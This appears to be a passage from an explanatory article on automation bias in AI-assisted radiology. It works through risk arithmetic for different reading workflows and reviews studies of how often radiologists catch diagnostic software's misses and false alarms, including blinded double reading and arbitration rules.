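Suppose a later step catches 20% of the remaining misses in time and half of the rest cause harm. Each remaining miss then has a 40% chance of harming the patient (0.8 × 0.5). For autonomous reporting, assume for now that every flagged patient goes straight to further tests.

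| Workflow | Missed among the 10 that the AI misses | Missed among the 90 that the AI flags | Total misses | Patients harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader without AI | 3 | 12 | 15 | 6.0 |
| Autonomous reporting | 10 | 0 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Concurrent reading | 6 | 2.7 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| Reader-first review | 3 | 2.7 | 5.7 | 2.3 |

The decimals are averages over many batches of 10,000 scans. The chain formula gives the harm that starts with an AI miss, which in concurrent reading is 0.001 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 2.4 patients in every 10,000 scans. Rejected flags account for the other 1.1.

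Concurrent reading causes some new misses. The reader alone would have found 7 of the 10 patients the software misses, but finds only 4 when the screen shows a "normal" result, so three patients are worse off because of the tool. But the software's flags help the reader find about nine patients they would otherwise have missed, so total misses still fall from 15 to 8.7.

A doctor who investigates only the three induced misses could reasonably conclude that the software is dangerous, while a manager could overlook that it left some patients worse off by looking only at the totals. Autonomous reporting changes the result for even more patients, because the software finds 12 whom the reader would have missed and misses 7 whom the reader would have found.

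Concurrent reading has 42% fewer misses than reading without AI but 53% more than reader-first review, so whether it looks good depends on the comparison. A breast screening programme would need a different baseline from either of these, because it already has two human readers.

The right comparison depends on the decision a hospital faces. If a department has no AI and can only buy a tool that displays its output immediately, the relevant difference is between 15 misses and 8.7. If the same tool can hide its output until the reader has recorded an opinion, leaving that setting off leads to three more misses per 10,000 scans, which a comparison with unaided reading would not show.

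A risk chart could also hide these differences. Suppose a manufacturer uses the label "remote" for any harm that occurs in between 1 and 10 of every 10,000 scans. All four workflows would get that label, since their rates range from 2.3 to 6.0 harmed patients per 10,000 scans. In a hospital group that reads 100,000 scans a year, the worst workflow would harm about 37 more patients a year than the best.

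The probability of harm also depends on the unit used. Van Vroonhoven notes that manufacturers may express probability per use, per procedure, per device or within a population. In concurrent reading, the chance of harm from a miss is 0.035% per scan but 3.5% per patient with the disease, and the second figure is more relevant to those patients.

### False alarms

Compared with autonomous reporting, concurrent reading prevents only 1.3 misses per 10,000 scans. Whether that is worth a radiologist's time depends largely on false alarms, which the table does not include.

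The other 9,900 patients in the example are healthy, and the software wrongly flags 990 of them. Only about one flag in 12 is correct. A reader who dismisses 80% of the false alarms sends 198 healthy patients for further tests. The reader also accepts 87.3 correct flags, so about three in ten of the flagged patients sent for tests have the disease.

If the hospital sent every flagged patient straight for tests, 990 healthy people would be tested. It could avoid most of those tests by having a radiologist read the flagged scans first, which is how autonomous reporting schemes for "normal" films usually work. But a radiologist who rejects 80% of the false flags, leaving 198, will probably reject some correct ones too. If that radiologist also rejects 3% of the correct flags, autonomous reporting has 12.7 misses and about 5.1 harmed patients. The hospital therefore can't reduce false alarms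 to 198 and keep misses at the 10 shown in the table.

A chain for false alarms has the same structure as the one for misses, but catching the error later does not have the same effect. A patient benefits when a CT scan finds a cancer that an X-ray report missed, but by the time a CT scan shows that an alarm was false, the patient has already had the worry, the radiation from the scan itself and perhaps a biopsy.

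Suppose needless tests cause a complication in one healthy patient in 100. Testing 198 healthy people would then harm about two of them, and testing 990 would harm about ten, which is more than the misses harm in any of the workflows. However, a typical complication may be much less serious than a late cancer diagnosis, and a single count of "harmed patients" would hide that difference.

Haimerl and Reich propose assigning a cost to each kind of error and comparing the total expected cost. In their calculations, a tenfold change in the ratio between the costs of a miss and a false alarm raised the total risk by up to 196%. Most of the recent medical machine learning papers they sampled used accuracy measures that ignored the clinical consequences of each type of error.

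Whether the tool is worth using can depend on how much worse people consider a miss than a false alarm. Suppose the reader alone would have sent 150 healthy patients for tests, and the reader with the software sends 198. Concurrent reading then adds 48 false alarms and prevents 6.3 misses, so it is worthwhile if one miss is worse than about eight false alarms. Most people would probably accept that trade-off for an aggressive cancer, but they might not for a slow-growing condition that rarely causes symptoms. If the reader alone would have sent 250 healthy patients for tests, the tool would reduce both kinds of error and there would be no trade-off.

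### How the calculation can mislead

The arithmetic is simple, so a bad estimate usually comes from bad inputs. For instance, an assessor can underestimate the risk by treating the reader's and the software's errors as independent. In the example, the reader alone misses 3 of the 10 cancers that the software misses, because some cancers are hard for both to detect. In concurrent reading, the reader misses 6 of them, because the software's output also influences the reader. An assessor who assumed independence would apply the reader's overall miss rate of 15% to those 10 cancers and expect the reader to miss only 1.5. The assessor would then predict 0.6 harmed patients from AI misses in every 10,000 scans, whereas the true figure in concurrent reading is 2.4. Determining when two checks are independent requires evidence about the particular readers and tools.

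Counting a safeguard twice has a similar effect. An assessor might enter the 6 misses that remain after concurrent reading as the initial risk, then list "a radiologist reviews every scan" as a safeguard and apply the 40% catch rate again. The recorded risk would fall by 40%, from 6 misses and 2.4 harmed patients to 3.6 and 1.4, although nothing in the department had changed.

The unclear meaning of "existing controls" makes this mistake easier, although Safehand does not report any cases of it. The division of work between manufacturers and hospitals may also contribute. A manufacturer can lower its risk estimate to account for the radiologist's check, and a hospital can then start from that estimate and lower it again for the same check. Each could also assume that the other has made sure the check works.

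The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare recommended that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers state clearly who delivers the required risk controls, according to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) reports that the UK's medical device regulator has accepted all 44 recommendations, but this does not immediately change the law. A clear contract would help prevent double counting, though it would not show how many errors the radiologist catches.

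The example also assumes that every miss is equally likely to cause harm. This favours autonomous reporting, because 7 of its 10 misses are cancers that a radiologist would have seen. These may be larger or more advanced, so missing them could be worse. If each of those seven had an 80% chance of causing harm when nobody caught it later, instead of 50%, autonomous reporting would harm 5.7 patients. Its advantage over the unaided reader would almost disappear, even though it would still miss five fewer cancers.

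The catch rate most needs measuring, and the standards give little help with it. In June 2026, ISO published guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. The final draft (ISO, 2026) called human oversight critical for the safe use of devices that can act with little or no user involvement, and recommended that the team assessing the risks include people who know the clinical workflow. NSF's review of the published guidance, *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), praises the table of hazards, which includes users trusting the device too much, but says the guidance rarely explains "how much or how to measure".

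A manufacturer can therefore list automation bias as a hazard, name the radiologist as the safeguard and enter a catch rate that nobody has measured. In the example, that rate has a large effect on the result, even when the software's accuracy stays the same. With concurrent reading, there would be 12.7 total misses and 5.1 harmed patients if the reader caught none of the software's misses, but 5.7 misses and 2.3 harmed patients if the reader caught 7.

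Even a measured catch rate may be very imprecise, because good software misses few cancers. If a hospital's readers caught 4 of 10 AI misses, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 74%. Concurrent reading could then miss anywhere from about 5 to 11 or 12 cancers per 10,000 scans, too wide a range to show whether it is safer than autonomous reporting. Collecting 100 AI misses would take 100,000 scans at the rate in the example, plus a reliable way to find the cancers that both the software and the reader had missed. Researchers can get an answer sooner by giving readers a set of scans with many known AI errors, but the readers then know that they are in an experiment.

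## Whether radiologists catch the AI's mistakes

Radiologists can fail to catch two kinds of AI mistake. In an *error of omission*, the tool leaves a tumour unmarked and the radiologist, reassured by the missing mark, does not report it. In an *error of commission*, the tool marks something harmless and the radiologist reports it as disease. Either error is automation bias only if the radiologist would have judged the scan correctly without the AI. Some tumours are so faint that the radiologist would have missed them anyway, so researchers need to know how the same radiologists read the same scans without AI.

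Radiologists can also give correct AI advice too little weight, which is known as *automation neglect*. This doesn't let AI errors through, but it means ignoring flags that could have helped a patient. The same radiologist may dismiss a correct flag on one scan and accept a false one on another, so evidence of neglect does not rule out automation bias.

### Cancers that the tool missed

In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 10 readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each reader assessed 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with Lunit's commercial AI tool, which scored suspicious regions out of 100 and marked any that scored 10 or more. The researchers knew from pathology results or three years of follow-up which women had cancer.

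The researchers chose cases on which the tool was often wrong. It had missed cancer in 14 of the 40 women who had it and falsely marked 14 of the 20 women who did not.

On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median catch rate (sensitivity) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A typical reader found about ten of them alone but only five or six with the AI result on screen. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the full paper, reports a p-value of 0.002 for this drop. If the test compared each reader's two scores, 0.002 is the lowest p-value possible with ten readers, and it means that all ten did worse with AI.

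The eye tracking showed a much smaller change. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without. Taib wrote in the paper that reduced search effort had led to undetected lesions (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). But a 6% drop in fixations seems too small to explain such a large fall in detection. An average over the whole reading also cannot show whether readers never looked at the tumour or looked at it and dismissed it.

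The result for false alarms is harder to interpret, because the readers did better with the tool even when it was wrong. On the 14 healthy women whom the tool had falsely marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. These films were difficult, since the readers alone had wrongly recalled almost four in five of the women. The tool's scores may have reassured them, as a reader could reasonably take a score of 35 out of 100 to mean "probably nothing". AuntMinnie describes one normal mammogram with three marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without AI, but only two did so with it.

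Hall concludes that false marks pose little risk because the readers handled them well. That seems too generous, because at a specificity of 39% the readers still recalled about three in five of the healthy women.

Every reader did the unaided round first, so something other than the AI may have changed between the rounds. Both results point towards fewer recalls in the second round. If the readers had simply become more reluctant to recall anyone, they would have found fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms even while ignoring the tool. Having half of them start with AI would have tested this explanation. There is some evidence against it, because according to Taib, the readers' eye movements changed only on cases where the tool was wrong, and a general change of habit should also have appeared on the others.

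The set of cases was also small. It included only 14 missed cancers, so each one changed a reader's sensitivity by seven percentage points, and a different 14 could have given a noticeably different result. The readers had little experience with AI, and the study tested only one company's tool. The tool was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

The study is good evidence that a missing mark can make experienced readers overlook cancers they are able to see, but weaker evidence of how often this happens in a screening clinic.

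### Wrong suggestions and the reader's experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw suggestions described as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

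| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right with their accuracy when it was wrong. People often cite them as the damage that wrong AI advice does, but measuring that damage requires a comparison with unaided reading. If the inexperienced radiologists would have scored 60% alone, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. If they would have scored 80% alone, correct suggestions made no difference and wrong ones caused the whole 60-point gap.

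The gap shows that the suggestions strongly influenced the radiologists, provided the two groups of mammograms were about equally hard. It also shows that experience helps, though not enough. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the most experienced group, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, still chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Some of those mistakes may have mattered little to a patient, because neighbouring categories can lead to the same biopsy.

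In a later experiment, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, first alone and then with AI advice. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, making them wrong but still plausible. According to the report, the radiologists followed wrong advice more often than their profession may like to admit.

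Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled test of whether radiologists catch false alarms in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. They studied software that looks for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst and bleed. Nine radiologists read 20 MR scans of the brain's arteries twice, once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. In each session they used the software for one set of scans and not for the other, so that a change between sessions would not be mistaken for an effect of the AI. Ten of the scans contained at least one false alarm.

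Three of the radiologists were trainees with a year or less of experience in brain imaging. Without AI, they rated the falsely marked spots as "certainly not" an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings. When they could see the false marks, they did so in seven, and they recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times instead of nine. The three specialists in brain imaging gave the "certainly not" rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. In a group with intermediate experience, the number fell from 18 without AI to 14 with it, a difference that chance could explain.

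A hospital that judged the AI only by these false alarms would reject a useful tool. Across all 20 scans, the trainees found 69% of the aneurysms without AI and 100% with it. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, although with so few scans the drop could be due to chance. The trainees accepted too many of the AI's false marks, but they also accepted its correct ones, and missing an aneurysm is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary MRI. All three groups also read faster with AI.

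Two readers told the researchers that they would feel compelled to follow up a finding the AI had marked, even if they doubted it, because of the possible legal consequences. Counting accepted flags would therefore overstate how much readers trust the software.

Many of the readers also assumed that the company had tuned the software to find almost everything, so they worried little about aneurysms it might miss. The researchers designed the test around false alarms, so it could not measure how this confidence affects readers when the software misses an aneurysm. Taib's readers were far more experienced than the trainees in Munich, but their detections still fell by almost half when the tool missed a cancer. Experience seems to protect readers better against a false mark than against a missing one, probably because they can check a false mark by looking at one spot but must search the whole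 image for something the software missed.

### Correct advice that radiologists underuse

The largest of these experiments seems to point the other way. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of findings on chest X-rays of past patients. For some readings, the radiologists saw only the X-ray. For others, they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history or both. Because many of the findings have no definitive test, the researchers used the average opinion of five senior chest radiologists as the correct answer.

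The AI agreed with these experts more closely than 78% of the participating radiologists did. When the radiologists could see the AI's output, their estimates moved 18% closer to it but became no more accurate on average. Access to the clinical history brought their estimates 4% closer to the experts' answer.

On average, the gains and losses in radiologists' accuracy from using AI cancelled out. Accuracy improved when the AI gave a finding a very low probability, and when the radiologist was unsure. It fell when the AI's prediction was uncertain, or when the radiologist had been confident that the finding was absent.

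To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines all the evidence correctly. They express beliefs as odds, so a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The AI's output has a *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more often that output occurs in patients with the finding than in patients without it. The model is then

log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

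The weight *b* measures how much the radiologist relies on the AI, and *d* measures how much they rely on their own reading. Both weights equal 1 for an ideal reader. Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as *b* greater than *d*, and automation neglect as *b* less than *d*.

Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of disease at 20%, and the AI's output is six times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. If the radiologist gives the output full weight, the odds rise from 0.25 to 1.5, which is a probability of 60%. If *b* is one half, the probability rises only to 38%. In the model that best fitted the data, the radiologists showed this kind of neglect. Distrust does not seem to explain it, since only 16% said afterwards that they thought the AI was inaccurate.

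The radiologists' other mistake was to treat the AI's output as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. If a faint shadow worries the radiologist and also prompts the AI's warning, the warning adds little. A radiologist who counts it as a second piece of evidence becomes too confident. According to Agarwal and colleagues, neglect alone would never make AI advice harmful, because the radiologist's assessment would still move in the right direction, only not far enough. Double counting, however, can leave a radiologist worse off with the AI than without it.

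This contradicts Taib's result less directly than it may seem, because a radiologist can underweight AI advice and still follow it when it is wrong. For example, a radiologist might think a mass is 60% likely to be cancer and recall patients whenever cancer seems more likely than not. The AI then gives a "normal" output, which is nine times as common in healthy patients as in patients with cancer. If she gives that output half the weight it deserves, her estimate falls to 33% and she doesn't recall the patient. An ideal reader would give it full weight and lower the estimate to 14%. If the AI is wrong, both readers miss the cancer, and the ideal reader is more confident in the wrong answer.

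A drop in radiologists' accuracy when the AI is wrong cannot prove that they trust it too much, because anyone who gives good advice some weight will sometimes make a mistake by following it. Taib and colleagues measured how often readers catch the AI's errors, which a hospital needs to know to estimate its risk. Agarwal and colleagues measured whether radiologists use the AI's advice sensibly across all cases, which matters more for deciding whether to show it to them.

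The two experiments also presented the AI's output differently. Agarwal's participants saw a percentage for each finding, while Taib's saw either marks on the image or no marks. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, tested how people respond to recommendations without a percentage. They asked 377 members of the public to judge whether people in photographs were over 21, then showed them an AI recommendation of "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21".

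Participants who were confident barely shifted their opinions when the AI agreed with them. They shifted most when it contradicted a confident opinion, and less when they had been unsure. The pattern also appeared among participants who knew how accurate the AI was. The model that Agarwal and colleagues used predicts nearly the reverse, and two other models fitted the data better. Judging ages is very different from reading X-rays, but if radiologists respond similarly, a plain "normal" may have its greatest effect on a reader who was confident of having found a cancer, as happened with the Seoul film.

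Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's output. Their evidence comes from an academic algorithm and two broad categories of chest finding, so the conclusion may not apply to a modern cancer detector. RSNA (2025) quotes Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author, as saying "We're stuck between distrust and dependence", and the experiments show signs of both.

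### Five years of alerts in a health system

The researchers in these experiments could check readers against a known answer, which hospitals seldom have. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, who studied the tool for blood clots in the lungs, had data on 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists but no independent check on which readings were correct. About 54,000 of the scans predate the tool, so the agreement figures come from the other 62,900.

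The 97% agreement with the tool's negative results is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who called a random tenth of the scans positive would have agreed with 90% of those results. In 1.6% of scans, roughly 1,000, a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the tool had not flagged. These were about 15% of all the clots radiologists reported in that period. If most of these diagnoses were right, human review kept hundreds of AI errors from reaching patients, which is the best evidence here for the view that it is a strong safeguard.

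The radiologists' catch rate is still unknown, because nobody knows how many clots both they and the tool missed. Both found no clot in about 55,000 scans. Assuming all 1,000 extra diagnoses were right, the radiologists caught nearly 80% of the tool's misses if 0.5% of those scans contained a clot, and fewer than half if 2% did.

The fall in rejected flags, from 30% in the first year to 12% by the second, is just as hard to interpret. Take 1,000 flags in each year, so that rejections drop from 300 to 120, and consider two hospitals:

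| | False flags in each 1,000 | Rejected in year one | Rejected in year two | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists learn | 100 | All 100 false flags and 200 correct ones | All 100 false flags and 20 correct ones | 180 more patients with a clot get the right diagnosis |
| Radiologists defer | 300 | All 300 false flags | 120 false flags | 180 patients without a clot get a wrong diagnosis |

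Both hospitals would report the same fall, so telling them apart would require an independent reading of the rejected and accepted flags. Other factors could also have contributed. The company improved the software's display during the study, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention that fear of liability may push radiologists to agree with a flag.

Their figures for individual radiologists are weak evidence that radiologists deferred to the tool. The median radiologist rejected about 20% of positive flags at the start and none by the end. Unless the tool had almost stopped raising false alarms, some radiologists must have been accepting them. But many received only a few flags a year, so some may have rejected none because all their flags were correct. The most sceptical 5% rejected at least 65% of flags at first, 30% by the second year and about 50% by the fifth.

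Repeat scans within 30 days offer a partial check on radiologists' rejections of the tool's flags. Among patients whose first flag was rejected, neither the tool nor the radiologist found a clot on the second scan in 65% of cases, and both found one in 31%. Radiologists may have been wrong to reject the flags in that 31%, or new clots may have formed between scans. Judging by the percentages, this group had only about 26 patients, and doctors are more likely to rescan patients who are getting worse.

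The timing of the alerts may also have helped the radiologists resist them. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after the scan was open, so many may have begun to form an opinion first. Radiologists might defer to the AI more than they did here if they work at a hospital where its result is waiting when they open the scan.

### Whether rare errors are harder to catch

The laboratory studies may exaggerate the danger. The tool was wrong on almost half of Taib's cases, half of the aneurysm scans contained a false alarm, and the readers knew that their answers would not affect a patient. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that evidence from simulated reading experiments is a signal that needs further testing and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. Sánchez finds stronger evidence, from randomised trials, that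 AI helps with detection tasks.

Studies with a more ordinary mix of AI results also tend to be reassuring. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) describes an eye-tracking experiment at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. With AI, the radiologists detected cancer more accurately and spent longer looking at the areas that contained tumours. Jessie Gommers, a lead researcher, said wrong suggestions could mislead radiologists, but argued that the risk is fairly low because the best tools perform as well as radiologists.

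Gommers also said a low AI score probably reassured the radiologists and helped them move faster through normal cases. Taib's readers seem to have done the same. This saves time on the many normal films but makes radiologists less likely to catch a cancer on the few where the tool has missed one.

*What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, by Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, contrasts Taib's study with one published a week later, in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate towards that of breast specialists. Pesapane thinks the human reader explains the difference. A simpler explanation is that Taib's alarming figure comes only from cancers the tool missed, while the other study's figure includes all the cancers it found. One tool could produce both figures, as in the example of 10,000 scans.

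Laboratory studies therefore do exaggerate the total harm. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard visual search researcher, as saying that about 0.4% of a North American screening population has breast cancer, or 40 women in 10,000. Suppose a tool finds 36 of these cancers and misses four. At the rates in Taib's study, a reader would catch 2.8 of the four alone and 1.6 with the AI result in view, so the reader would miss a little over one extra cancer per 10,000 women. The tool would make up for this if its marks helped the reader find two of the other 36 that the reader would have missed alone.

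But a low total does not mean that the catch rate is higher in a clinic than in the laboratory, and it may well be lower. Wolfe notes that readers miss a larger share of cancers as cancers become rarer. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* tested this with breast screening readers. Its discussion reports that when only 1% of cases had cancer, readers missed the same cancers that were found when half did. Readers in the 1% condition missed more even though they believed that they were doing their real job, which one would expect to make them more careful. Those in the 50% condition knew that they were in an experiment.

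AI makes the problem worse on the mammograms it leaves unmarked, where a human check matters most. Suppose the tool in the example also marks the mammograms of 10% of the healthy women. One in 250 of all mammograms shows a cancer, but only four in almost 9,000 of the unmarked ones do, or about one in 2,200. A reader who assesses 5,000 mammograms a year would encounter a cancer missed by the tool about twice a year, whereas each reader in Taib's experiment encountered 14 such cancers in a set of 60.

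Radiologists will also get little feedback on these films. If a radiologist accepts a wrong "normal", nothing reveals the mistake until the patient has symptoms or another scan, and the radiologist may never hear about it. Meanwhile, thousands of correct results give them good reason to trust the tool. Paola Clauser, who wrote an editorial on Taib's study that Hall quotes, warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to an accurate system may not notice when a software update makes it worse.

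Accurate computer marks, by contrast, reduce misses, according to *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, which describes the tendency to miss rare targets as resistant to many attempts to reduce it. *The message matters* cites estimates that readers miss 20–40% of cancers at the first screening, which leaves plenty of room for such help. However, the marks help only where the tool has found something. Readers must still search the unmarked films, where they now expect even less to find a cancer. In Kunar's (2022) laboratory research, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed fewer rare cancers when they searched the image before seeing the marks.

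Long-term use of AI could also weaken the skill doctors need to catch its mistakes. Sánchez cites a study of doctors who had routinely used AI during colonoscopies. When they went back to working without it, they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 22.4% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before the AI was introduced. The study had no control group, so something else may have caused the drop, and colonoscopy is a different task from reading scans.

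The prevalence experiment does not fully support the argument that rare errors are harder to catch, because it varied how often readers met a cancer rather than how often they met an AI error. The effect may not be equally large for both. Radiologists might treat an unmarked film like any other film that is probably normal, or they might check it more carefully because they know that nobody else will. Researchers could test this by placing old mammograms with known AI misses in a clinic's ordinary reading lists, one among hundreds of unmarked films, and counting how many the readers flag for recall.

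## When a second check is independent

A second check on a scan helps most when it fails on different patients from the first. Two checks are *independent* if the failure of one doesn't change the chance that the other fails. Checks in radiology are rarely independent, for two reasons.

Two readers can make the same error because of *shared difficulty*. Some tumours are small, faint or hidden by dense tissue, so a radiologist will often miss the ones the software misses. Errors can also match through *influence*, when the second reader knows the first opinion and moves towards it. The Seoul radiologist had found the 65-year-old man's mass without software, so shared difficulty cannot explain the later change to "normal".

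Screening programmes can *blind* the second reader, which means hiding the first opinion until the second reader has recorded their own. This stops the first opinion from influencing the second, and would have done so in the Seoul reading, but it does not make a faint tumour easier to see.

### How often both readers miss

Suppose that one reader misses a share *p1* of the patients who have the disease and another misses a share *p2*. If their misses are independent, both readers miss *p1* × *p2* of these patients. In general, the share that both miss is

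*p1* × *p2* + *r* × √(*p1*(1 − *p1*) × *p2*(1 − *p2*))

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when the misses are independent and rises as the readers tend to miss the same patients. The formula is the usual definition of a correlation, rearranged. A yes-or-no event with probability *p* has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)), and multiplying *r* by the two standard deviations gives the joint misses beyond those expected by chance.

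If two readers miss 15% and 10% of ill patients, and their misses are independent, both will miss 1.5 of every 100 ill patients on average. A correlation of 0.14 between their misses doubles that to 3, and even a correlation of 0.3 more than triples it, to 4.7. The worst possible result is 10, which happens when the reader with the 15% miss rate misses every patient the other reader misses. The correlation is then about 0.79.

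The example of 10,000 scans used these miss rates. The 3 joint misses when the reader worked alone correspond to an *r* of 0.14, and the 6 joint misses in concurrent reading correspond to an *r* of about 0.61. The scans were equally difficult in both cases, so the tool's influence on the reader accounts for the whole rise. A high correlation means the reader is a poor safeguard against the tool's misses, but using the tool still reduced total misses in the example.

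### What blinding changes in breast screening

Some English breast screening centres hide the first reader's opinion from the second, and others show it. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two practices using records of 1,119,191 women at 43 centres. About a third of the women had a blinded second reader.

When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader also recalled her in 74.7% of cases if they could see the first reader's decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader did not recall her, the second reader did so in 2.3% of cases either way. The first reader's decision seems to have influenced the second reader only when it was to recall the woman.

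Nearly all these women were healthy, so second readers could have copied the first reader on the few films with a missed cancer without changing the 2.3% figure much. They seem not to have done so, since unblinded second readers found 7.9 cancers per 10,000 women that the first reader had not recalled, and blinded ones found 7.6. In Taib's experiment, by contrast, readers overlooked many more cancers when the AI left them unmarked. Those readers may have trusted a missing AI mark more than the second readers here trusted a colleague's "normal".

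If the second reader copies a mistaken recall, the two matching opinions usually bypass arbitration, so nobody questions the false alarm. When second readers were blinded to the first reader's opinion, the programme recalled 3.96% of women after arbitration, compared with 4.16% without blinding, and a larger share of the recalled women had cancer (22.1% compared with 20.6%). Blinding may not explain the whole difference, because first readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded, even though first readers had no earlier opinion to copy.

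The same data show that assuming independence can be misleading. In the blinded group, the programme detected 3,355 cancers. The second reader had flagged 3,226 of them, and the first reader had flagged 2,937 of those, or 91%. Only the first reader had flagged the other 129. If the two readers were independent, the first reader would also have found about 91% of the cancers that the second reader missed, and only about 13 cancers would have escaped both.

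In the next three years, 724 women in this group whom the programme had not recalled developed an *interval cancer*, one found between screening rounds. Some of these tumours were probably invisible or absent on the day of screening, so the number that both readers missed is lower than 724, but it is almost certainly far higher than 13.

Counting every interval cancer as a joint miss gives a correlation of about 0.72 with blinding and 0.73 without it. This way of counting makes both figures too high, but they are almost equal. In this programme, blinding seems to have done little to stop both readers from missing the same cancers.

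A Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, which Cooper and colleagues cite, found a larger benefit from blinding. The programme detected 83.1% of cancers with blinding and 75.5% without, though false alarms rose with blinding from 2.2% to 2.6% of women. It recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed, so a second reader who saw a cancer could get the woman recalled without the first reader's agreement. If the second reader instead deferred to the first reader's "normal", no arbitrator had a chance to correct the mistake.

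Blinding also depends on the readers. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, UK reporting systems let second readers see the first reader's opinion if they choose. Current European guidelines make no recommendation on whether they should.

### Turning two opinions into one decision

A programme with two readers needs a rule for combining their opinions. It can recall a patient if either reader is suspicious, recall only if both are, or send disagreements to arbitration.

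Of the same 100 ill patients, the reader misses 15 and the software misses 10, including 3 whom both miss, so they disagree about 19. If the software also wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 healthy patients and the reader wrongly flags 150, including 50 whom both flag, they disagree about 1,040 healthy patients. An arbitrator reviews all the disagreements and recalls 15 of the 19 ill patients and 104 of the 1,040 healthy ones.

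| Rule | Ill patients missed | Healthy patients recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall if either is suspicious | 3 | 1,090 |
| Recall only if both are suspicious | 22 | 50 |
| Arbitrate disagreements | 7 | 154 |

Arbitration looks best here. It misses fewer than half as many cancers as the reader alone, with almost the same number of false alarms. But it requires 1,059 extra reviews, and the result depends on a hypothetical arbitrator who correctly judges 79% of the disputed cases with cancer and 90% of those without.

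The harm from correlated errors depends on the recall rule. If one suspicious reader is enough for a recall, the programme misses only the cancers that both readers miss. If both readers must be suspicious, the only healthy patients it recalls are those whom both wrongly flag. Arbitration corrects neither kind of shared error, because the arbitrator sees only the cases on which the readers disagree.

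A second reader finds more cancers but tends to raise proportionally more false alarms for each extra one. In the Dutch study *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, adding a blinded second reader raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 screens and recalls from 30 to 36. With a single reader, about one in five recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with between one in seven and one in eight of the additional recalls. One would expect this if the cancers the first reader misses are the difficult ones.

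An arbitrator can also discard what an independent reader has found. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres to compare the two original human readers with a pairing of the first human reader and an AI tool. The tool came from Google, whose staff co-wrote the paper. Following each centre's usual rules, pairs of readers then arbitrated only disagreements at one centre and all recalls at the other.

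The researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted the cancers detected at the original screening, interval cancers, and cancers found at the next screening round. The detection rates look low because no reader could have seen all of these cancers at the original screening.

| | Two human readers | Human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that at least one reader flagged | 55.7% | 65.4% |
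| Cancers recalled after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Healthy women whom neither reader flagged | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Healthy women not recalled after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |

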